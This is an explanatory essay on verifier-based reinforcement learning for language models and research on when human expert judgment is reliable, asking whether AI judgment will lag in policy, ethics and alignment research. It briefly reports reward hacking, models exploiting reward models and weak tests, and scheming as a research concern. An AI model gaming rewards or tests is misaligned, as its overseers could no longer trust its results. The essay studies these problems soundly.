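# What Verifier-Based Training Implies for AI Judgment Where Feedback Is Poor

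## How verifiers train models, and which tasks lack one

Developers train large language models in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Later stages train it to follow instructions and solve problems. One of these later stages, verifier-based training, has become far more important since late 2024. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding exercises, and reward the model whenever an answer passes. The checking program is called a verifier. Most researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open models.

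Many questions people want AI systems to answer can't be checked by a program, such as whether a housing policy will do more good than harm, whether a moral argument is sound, or whether a new AI system is safe to release. Research on human experts suggests that practice makes judgment reliable only where the environment is regular and feedback is quick and clear. These two observations lead to the forecast that models will become very good at checkable tasks but stay noticeably weaker at judgment in policy, ethics and AI safety research. How plausible this forecast is depends partly on what verifier-based training does to a model and which tasks it can be used for.

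### How a verifier changes a model

Lambert's textbook on this family of methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes the procedure as a short cycle. The model writes several answers to each of many questions. The training program then adjusts the model towards the correct answers, and the cycle repeats on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Each adjustment changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is, so that the wording of a successful answer becomes slightly more probable. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy.

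A verifier can be very simple. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model may reason at any length, but it has to put its final answer in a marked box. A short script compares the contents of the box with 77 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the program on inputs with known outputs, so a function for Fibonacci numbers must return 55 when the input is 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checkers, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses in games. A task does not need a single correct answer, since many different programs can pass the same tests. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which would have obscured this point.

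How strongly each answer should count is a matter of arithmetic. A widely used recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and an answer with a negative one becomes less so.

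Suppose the model writes eight answers to a competition problem and two of them pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. Two answers lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or +1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or −0.58. (This calculation divides the sum of squared distances by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one fewer, as statisticians often do, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages sum to zero, so the total upward push on the passing answers equals the total downward push on the failing ones. A passing answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers pass. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been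 +2.65.

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, of an answer. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct answer and discourages the good steps in an answer that went wrong only in its last line. Over many questions these errors should largely cancel out, but the reward still depends on the result and not the reasoning that led to it. To keep the model from changing too much, GRPO also stops rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a set limit and adds a penalty for differing from an earlier version of the model.

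If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight pass. *DAPO* (2025), a later recipe, discards both kinds of question and draws replacements. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty and may limit the model's progress on problems at the edge of its ability. It instead samples more answers to hard questions, which helps up to a point. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all of eight attempts 92% of the time, and all of 64 attempts 53% of the time. If the success rate is zero, no amount of sampling produces a signal. Verifier-based training therefore requires a model that already succeeds occasionally, and it makes those successes more frequent.

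*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes verifier-based training on a large scale. After pre-training a model, R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The company sampled 16 answers to each question and rewarded only correct results and proper formatting. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work partway through, although no reward had targeted that behavior.

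### When the score comes from a reward model

Training on a reward model uses the same loop with a different scorer. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one option over another. There is no reference answer, and a good response has to be clear, accurate and helpful. Developers therefore train a second model on comparisons between pairs of responses, usually made by people, until it can estimate which response a person would prefer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, and a reward model as one that scores the whole response without a reference. Reward models can therefore be used for almost any task where people can compare responses. But the score is an estimate, and a model in training will drift towards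 responses that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. Verifiers have a narrower version of the same weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a program can pass a weak set of tests without being correct.

How much DeepSeek could usefully train R1 on a task was limited by how far it could trust the scorer. The company did not use reward models for mathematics, coding and logic, because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, since longer exposure risked the same exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* calls scaling up reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where a dependable scorer is hard to build.

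### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives a general rule for this dependence. He begins by observing that checking an answer can be much easier or harder than finding one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some answers are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

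According to verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a computer can check many solutions at once.
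- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, though averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples makes up for it. Some of the other properties depend partly on how much effort people put in beforehand. A competition problem is trivial to check with an answer key, and so is a coding exercise with a thorough set of tests, but someone has to produce the key or the tests first. This preparation can therefore make some uncheckable tasks checkable.

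The evidence is too limited to justify the name "law". Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about checkable tasks and very little about the rest, because few people measured progress on them. The law also concerns tasks on which developers train a model directly. It doesn't specify how much of the resulting skill transfers to other tasks, although Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at verifiable tasks.

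### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Wei's properties describe what a verifier needs. Alignment research, the field that tries to ensure that AI systems act as their developers intend, has a vocabulary for what happens when people do the judging instead. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes the basic distinction in this vocabulary from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

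A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, as they often do about the implications of a research paper.

Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though the criteria are very hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues put much of writing in the same group. They think models write well because people can tell good prose from bad, which makes their ratings a reliable training signal.

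A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. One example from alignment research is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether its more capable successor is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues give an older example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

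Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out across thousands of comparisons, so a reward model can still learn roughly which answers are better. But if raters share a bias, the reward model learns it too, and further training may make answers more convincing without making them more correct. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not remove the bias.

A single job can also mix these categories. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behavior in another, ends in a crisp count of failures, but a person or model first has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read ambiguous transcripts.

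### Four ways feedback can fail

Feedback can come from human raters or from events, such as whether a bridge stands or a forecast comes true. Where events give a clear result, a task may be trainable even if people are poor judges of it. Events can fail to provide useful feedback in four ways.

Feedback can come late. The diet in Wei's example has a true effect on health, but measuring it takes years, which is too long when a training run needs thousands of rounds of practice. Models can still be trained on some delayed outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends verifier-based training to real-world events whose outcomes become known some time after the prediction. In *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) similarly trained a fairly small model on recent prediction-market questions.

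Feedback can also be ambiguous. Turtel and colleagues call the outcomes in forecasting very noisy as well as delayed. A forecast that gave rain a 70% chance, for example, may have been good even if the day stayed dry. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, mentions the task of writing a good document on company culture. The document might eventually affect the company's profits, but so does everything else the company does. Noise of this kind averages out over many similar cases, so it is most harmful where cases are few and dissimilar.

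Some questions never get feedback, however long people wait. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a category of conceptual research that neither experiments nor formal methods such as proof can settle, so people have to rely on "just thinking about it." His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some forms of political debate. People can still get objections from one another, but Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching consensus and making clear progress in these fields much weaker than its record in ordinary science.

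Finally, feedback can be dangerous to obtain. Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving an untested drug to a patient tests it directly, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not predict what happens in a person. The extreme case is releasing a very powerful AI system to find out whether it is aligned, which is a serious problem for plans to hand safety research to AI systems. Wei's properties cover delay, noise and the absence of an agreed answer, but they leave out danger because a wrong answer during training in mathematics or programming does almost no harm.

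The table places the three fields on this scheme, with mathematics and code for comparison.

| Field | Example of a judgment | Kind of task | Main problem with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Is this proof valid? | Crisp | None of the four |
| Policy | Will this tax cut emissions at an acceptable cost? | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise | Late and ambiguous |
| Ethics | Do present people owe anything to people not yet born? | Fuzzy, with no agreed way to check the judges | Never comes |
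| Alignment research: experiments | Does this method reduce deception on a given test? | Mostly crisp, with fuzzy choices inside | Prompt, but only about the test |
| Alignment research: safety of a powerful system | Will this system behave well once released? | Hard to supervise | Dangerous to obtain |

The rows are rough categories. Policy work includes some questions with quick answers, such as next month's unemployment rate, and others that depend on values and so belong with ethics. Alignment research gets two rows because its parts differ. Carlsmith thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about the step from a test result to a conclusion. Researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions, but they cannot safely find out by trying, so they use stand-ins such as honesty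 tests and must then judge how much these reveal.

### The forecast as an argument

With these pieces in place, the forecast about AI judgment becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Reliable judgment requires a regular environment and clean feedback, meaning feedback that is prompt, unambiguous and tied to whether the judgment was right.
2. Verifier-based training supplies these conditions only for tasks that a program can check.
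3. Skill from checkable tasks carries over poorly to other tasks.
4. Substitutes for a verifier, such as reward models, do not close the gap.
5. Policy, ethics and much alignment research lack clean feedback.

Therefore AI judgment in these fields will lag.

"Lag" here means lag behind what the same systems can do on checkable tasks. The conclusion does not imply that AI will judge worse than people, who work with the same poor feedback. The argument also depends on both of its middle steps. The lack of a verifier for policy matters little if skill carries over well from mathematics to policy, or if a good enough substitute for the verifier exists.

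All five premises are in dispute. The first rests on conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out for human experts, but language models do not learn the way people do. *Future-as-Label* and the forecasting work of Turtel and colleagues challenge the second by suggesting that late and noisy outcomes can also train a model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent opponent of the third. Bowkis and colleagues cite him for the view that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will generalize to other tasks, though they doubt it. Yin and colleagues found that mathematical training improved open-ended conversation somewhat, but far less than a reward model could. Researchers who build rubrics (written grading criteria) and AI judges reject the fourth premise, or at least hope to make it false. As for the fifth, Carlsmith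 expects automated researchers to do well on the empirical side of alignment, and then to help a great deal with the rest.

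## When practice makes human judgment reliable

The premise that reliable judgment needs a regular environment and clean feedback comes from research on human professionals. Kahneman and Klein gave a well-known statement of it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which is about when people should trust a professional's intuition. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions were remarkably good, while Kahneman had run many experiments in which intuitions went wrong. They expected to disagree on much, but over several years of discussion they found that they agreed on most points.

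### Two schools of research

Klein belongs to a school called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at their ordinary work. It grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider them at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight. They briefly showed masters and novices a chess position and asked them to recall it. As Larrick and Feiler (2015) explain in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook review, the masters remembered more only when the position could have come from a real game. Their advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed randomly, so they did not simply have better memories.

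In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have to decide within moments. Most commanders considered just one option, though the researchers had guessed that they would save time by comparing only two. A commander would recognize the kind of fire, think of a plausible action and imagine carrying it out. If the action seemed to work, the commander gave the order. If it had a flaw, the commander adjusted it or moved on to the next plausible action.

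Similarly, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. The researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them about specific cases and listed the cues they relied on. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program.

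Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, studies the mental shortcuts that lead people to wrong conclusions. Its founders had seen professionals' judgment fail. While serving in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he came to know them and could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Later he and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, two of them textbook authors, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. The statisticians followed their intuitions and ignored rules they knew. Other researchers in this tradition found that simple statistical formulas often predict outcomes better than clinicians do.

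The two schools also measure expertise differently. Naturalistic researchers compare professionals with the best people in the field, whom they usually identify by asking colleagues. Researchers on heuristics and biases compare professionals with the best possible use of the available information. An experienced clinician can easily be better than a novice and worse than a formula, so both schools can be right about the same person. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) gives another reason for the conflict, which is that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, whose subject matter is stable.

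### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's account of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation calls up information from the expert's memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired. Neither needs to be able to name the cues, just as a small child can tell a dog from a cat without listing the differences.

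If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognize, and the person must have had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions, both of them necessary:

- A high-validity environment, meaning one with stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions.
- An adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

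Where both hold, they expect skill to develop eventually in people with enough talent.

Fireground commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, as does an infant with an infection, and the professional soon finds out what happened. Stock picking fails the validity condition. If traders could reliably predict from public information that a share would rise, they would already have bought it, and its price would already reflect that information. A stock picker can therefore practice for decades and learn almost nothing about which shares will rise. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same group because Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers.

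People can also lack the opportunity to learn in a perfectly regular environment. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. Steel weakens predictably, but these firefighters had never had a chance to learn what happens to such a building.

An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an example, because a skilled player can identify favorable bets even though many of them lose. But chance makes the skill slower to learn and harder to detect. Suppose a good player wins 55% of even-money bets and a guesser wins 50%. Over 100 bets, the guesser still has an 18% chance of winning 55 or more. Over 1,000 bets, the chance of winning 550 or more is below 0.1%. People who forecast wars never see that many cases. Waters and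 Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, compare predicting Vladimir Putin's actions in Ukraine to learning a chess opening from a handful of games.

### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also be quick and clear but still misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment wicked when its feedback teaches people false lessons. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. To check, he felt their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which must have made him more confident in an ability he did not have. Feedback therefore counts as clean only if it is also tied to whether the judgment was right.

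Waters and Gobet distinguish regularity from feedback more sharply than Kahneman and Klein do, by separating the task environment (whether there are any relationships to learn) from the learning environment (whether feedback lets a person learn them). They call the learning environment kind if feedback is continuous, fast and accurate. Roulette has kind feedback, since the ball lands within seconds and the result is clear. But a balanced wheel has no pattern, so any pattern a gambler learns from it is false.

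This separation is useful because people can often improve a learning environment even when they can't change the task. The physician could have washed his hands, and a hospital can tell its doctors what happened to patients after they went home. No such change would help a roulette player. So when experts perform badly, it matters whether their field lacks regularities or only lacks good feedback about them. According to Waters and Gobet, political forecasting may lack both, which makes it hard to say how much improving the feedback would help.

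### Which professions develop expertise

Shanteau reviewed evidence on many professions and sorted them by how well their experienced members performed. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

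He then looked for features of the work that separated the groups:

| Work in which experts do well | Work in which experts do poorly |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | The thing judged keeps changing |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern people's behavior |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
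| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is not available |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| Problems break down into parts | Problems do not break down |

Three of these rows (predictability, repetition and feedback) match Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. The others are harder to interpret because the features tend to occur together. Soil, for example, stays the same, repeats from sample to sample and can be tested in a laboratory, so we can't tell from soil judges which of these advantages matters most. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain well even though the weather changes constantly. The weather follows regular physics, and forecasters see a result every day. A changing subject therefore seems to be less of an obstacle than missing feedback.

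Most policy judgments belong in the right-hand column and much of mathematics and programming belongs in the left-hand one, as the forecast about AI judgment assumes. But Shanteau was classifying human occupations and had no reason to consider training methods.

### Fractionated expertise

The three professions on both of Shanteau's lists are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors may judge "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money customers owe a company, much better than signs of fraud. Differences in feedback probably explain part of this gap. An auditor can compare an unpaid bill with later payments, but a successful fraud never comes to light, so the auditor who missed it never learns of the mistake. Weather forecasters are likewise better at predicting temperature and rain than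 hail, which is rarer and gives them fewer chances to learn.

Klein was thinking of experts who meet an unfamiliar situation in their usual job, such as a physician faced with a disease that fits no category. Good physicians often notice that the case is unusual and begin a deliberate search. Kahneman was more interested in professionals who apply real knowledge to a purpose it does not serve. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Both questions involve the same facts and vocabulary, so neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill ends.

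Skill also transfers poorly between fields. Larrick and Feiler call this one of the main findings of research on expertise, and note that the ability to escape checkmate is unrelated to the ability to detect fraud. The human evidence therefore supports the view, at least as a starting assumption, that skill at checkable tasks will not transfer to other fields.

### Why confidence does not mark the boundary

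Kahneman and Klein think experts usually feel no less sure when they leave the area of their skill, because people cannot observe where their intuitions come from. An answer that comes from long experience feels the same as one that comes from unknowingly answering an easier question. Suppose someone hears that Julie, a graduating student, could read fluently at age four, and has to guess her grade average. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading, and that guess feels to them like knowledge. But early reading predicts later grades only weakly, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's grade.

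People also feel sure when their information forms a consistent story, whether or not the information is any good, according to Kahneman and Klein. Several weak clues that repeat one another make a very consistent story. Interviews often provide such clues because a candidate's confident manner affects everything else they say, which may be why Kahneman felt so sure of his impressions of future officers. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

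Fractionated expertise makes the problem worse. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and often have good reason to trust those judgments. Feedback on their long-term judgments is delayed, sparse and ambiguous, so the confidence they carry over from short-term judgments goes uncorrected.

Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, will refer a question about an unfamiliar material to someone else. Kahneman and Klein associate this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. When feedback is clear, people appear to learn the limits of their skill along with the skill itself. If so, confidence is least informative in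 the fields where outsiders have the fewest other ways to check an expert. Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring confidence and asking instead how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

### How much practice explains

A separate line of research emphasizes practice itself. In 1993 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues reported that the best violinists at a music academy had practiced alone for more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, compared with about 4,600 for the least accomplished group. They called this deliberate practice and argued that how much of it people do largely explains differences in their performance. In *Outliers*, Malcolm Gladwell turned the finding into the "10,000-hour rule," which Ericsson rejected.

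*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested the claim by combining 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. It defined deliberate practice broadly, as structured activity created to improve performance. The average correlation between people's accumulated practice and their performance was 0.35. Squaring this gives the share of variance explained, so 12% of the variation in performance went along with differences in practice.

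The share differed greatly between domains. The authors published corrected figures in 2018, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* together with a corrected total of 14%:

| Domain | Variance explained, 2014 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |

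In the 2014 analysis, practice also explained more of the variance in more predictable activities: 24% in highly predictable ones such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. Macnamara and colleagues had forecast this order. It fits the view that practice helps most in regular environments, but their measure of predictability is different from validity. They rated how much a situation can change while a person acts and how many actions are possible. Poker or firefighting could score low on that scale and still offer valid cues.

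The figure for professions rests on only seven results from 321 people, so it supports the view that practice teaches little in ordinary work less strongly than it appears to. The participants were computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers, whose work is not much like a policy analyst's. Macnamara and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the figure: deliberate practice may be harder to define in such jobs, and participants may have started with different amounts of knowledge.

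All these percentages describe differences between people, which are easy to confuse with the effect of practice on one person. Hambrick and colleagues describe a student who trained for more than 200 hours to memorize strings of random digits and went from 7 digits to 79. Practice was obviously essential to his improvement, but if every student had trained for the same number of hours, practice would have explained none of the differences among them. Waters and Gobet distinguish the weak claim that practice is necessary for expertise from the strong claim that it is also sufficient. The strong claim appears to be wrong in chess, among other fields. In one sample, players who became masters reported from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice.

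### Ericsson's reply

In a 2014 commentary, Ericsson objected that Macnamara and colleagues had measured the wrong thing, and he rejected 87 of their 88 studies. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) defines deliberate practice much more narrowly, using music lessons as the model. A qualified teacher works with the student individually and sets a goal the student can picture. The student then practices a task that gives immediate feedback, and makes repeated attempts that come closer to the goal. If a student practices alone with clear goals but without a teacher, Ericsson and Harwell call it purposeful practice. They call merely doing one's job or playing with friends naive practice.

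They kept only 14 results that met their criteria for purposeful or deliberate practice. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. The correction matters because people remember their past practice imperfectly, and errors of memory make a correlation look weaker than it is. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 would mean no error:

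corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of practice × reliability of performance)

Correcting the correlation of 0.54 for reliabilities of 0.60 for practice and 0.80 for performance gives 0.54 ÷ √0.48, or 0.78. Squaring that means practice explains 61% of the variance in performance. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If both reliabilities are 0.80, practice explains only 46%. Hambrick and colleagues also found that seven of the eight results that Ericsson and Harwell counted as deliberate practice came from studies Ericsson had rejected in 2014. Practice with a teacher predicted performance hardly better than practice without one. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.51, a difference that chance could easily produce.

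Hambrick and colleagues have the stronger case on the size of the effect, since a definition that shifts between papers is very hard to test. But the dispute is mostly about talent. It leaves the premise about feedback largely intact, and neither side claims that experience alone makes judgment reliable. Ericsson's criteria require immediate feedback, so he would not expect 10,000 hours without it to produce an expert. His critics agree that people need some kind of training, and deny only that the amount of training explains most of the differences between people.

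### Breadth and early specialization

A more recent finding complicates the view that skill comes from concentrated practice in one field. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues, including Hambrick and Macnamara, reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. They found that star performers in youth and in adulthood were mostly different people. For example, the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten were nearly 90% different people.

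The better young performers had practiced their own discipline more, and other disciplines less, than weaker ones. But world-class adult athletes had practiced their main sport less, and other sports more, than athletes just below them, and had improved more slowly at first. On average they had spent nine years of childhood and adolescence doing two other sports. Nobel laureates had also worked more widely than winners of national science awards. These differences in breadth were moderate, at roughly half a standard deviation.

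Some of the comparisons use small samples. The finding that the top three chess players had been weaker at 14 than those ranked fourth to tenth rests on groups of 15 and 9 players. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), also argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection bias, raises the same concern about expertise research in general.

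Suppose scientists can become Nobel nominees through either a brilliant early record or outstanding later work. Nominees without the early record must have especially strong later work, so the two will look negatively related among nominees even if they are positively related among scientists overall. Selecting on adult performance alone would normally weaken the relationship without reversing it. How much of the pattern selection can explain therefore depends on how people entered each dataset. Güllich and colleagues considered and rejected some related artifacts, partly because the relationship was negative and not just weak, but Nivard says selection would produce a negative relationship.

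Even if its findings are correct, the review gives limited support to the hope that broad training improves judgment everywhere. Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the benefit of breadth: varied experience may make people better learners, help them find the field that suits them, or protect them from injury and burnout. Only the first would be a form of transfer. The extra disciplines were sports, sciences and arts in which people could practice and improve, and the review did not examine whether breadth produces skill in a field that offers no feedback of its own.

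### Slow reasoning and untested tasks

Most of the work on the two conditions concerns fast judgments, which come to mind before a person has reasoned about them. An analyst who spends three months on a housing policy works differently, writing down steps, checking figures and inviting objections. Kahneman and Klein agree that deliberate thought can correct intuition. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A quick check shows that the total would then be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Even at universities such as Harvard and MIT, about half of the students give the wrong answer.

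The answer to this puzzle can be checked with arithmetic. A housing analyst can check sums too, but has to judge which effects matter and how people will respond. Slow reasoning may therefore depend less on feedback than intuition does, but still depend on it at some steps. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, a deliberate method that doesn't require a known outcome. A team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The method is based on evidence that people think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain, but this evidence doesn't show that they then make better decisions.

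Verdicts on whole professions also apply to fewer tasks than they seem to. Clinical psychologists are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, but Waters and Gobet, following Kahneman, suggest that therapists may become skilled at talking with patients, whose reactions they see at once. Predicting how a patient will be doing years later is a different task. Physicists are on Shanteau's list of good performers, and Larrick and Feiler describe how they solve problems by identifying the underlying principle, while novices look at surface details. That skill does not establish whether a physicist can predict which research program will succeed.

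Researchers can measure expertise only by comparing judgments with an outcome or an agreed answer. They could show that stock pickers do badly because they could check the picks against later prices. Where nothing will ever settle a question, as with philosophers' intuitions about moral cases, this method can't show whether anyone is skilled. People then tend to identify experts by their reputation among colleagues or by how well they reason. Larrick and Feiler warn that an astrologer can reason consistently, and even eloquently, about the stars without predicting anything correctly.

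## Whether findings about human experts apply to trained models

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions describe how people acquire intuition, and language models acquire their abilities differently. A new doctor or analyst starts with little knowledge of the job, sees thousands of cases over a career and often has to judge quickly. A model has been trained on much of the profession's writing before it attempts any graded problems. It can then practice on far more cases than a person could, and write pages of reasoning before it answers. These differences mostly weaken the forecast that AI judgment will lag where feedback is poor, although the way models report their confidence mostly strengthens it.

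### Learning from the written record

Once researchers had written down the cues that experienced neonatal nurses relied on, new nurses could learn them from a training program. A language model can learn them too, if the text is in its pre-training data. Writing passes on what people learned from feedback, so a model may acquire sound judgment in a field where it has received none itself.

Research on human learning gives this idea some support. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers in which people predicted an outcome from a set of cues. They found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgment helped them learn. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did improve their use of the cues, although the effect on their final accuracy was less clear. Textbooks are full of information about such relationships. However,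 experimenters can state the true relationships in a laboratory task because they designed it, and nobody can do that for the long-run effects of a housing policy.

The written record is therefore only as good as the feedback its authors had. A model trained on the physics of 1880 would presumably have described the aether with confidence. If Hogarth's typhoid doctor had published his cases, his diagnoses would have looked brilliant. Raters' shared biases can add errors later in training. Bowkis and colleagues also expect models to make some mistakes that no person would make. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

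This inheritance suggests that a model's judgment in policy and ethics starts close to the level of informed human writing, which is much better than no skill at all. It does less to close the gap with mathematics, where training against a verifier can take a model beyond what people have written.

### Many more trials

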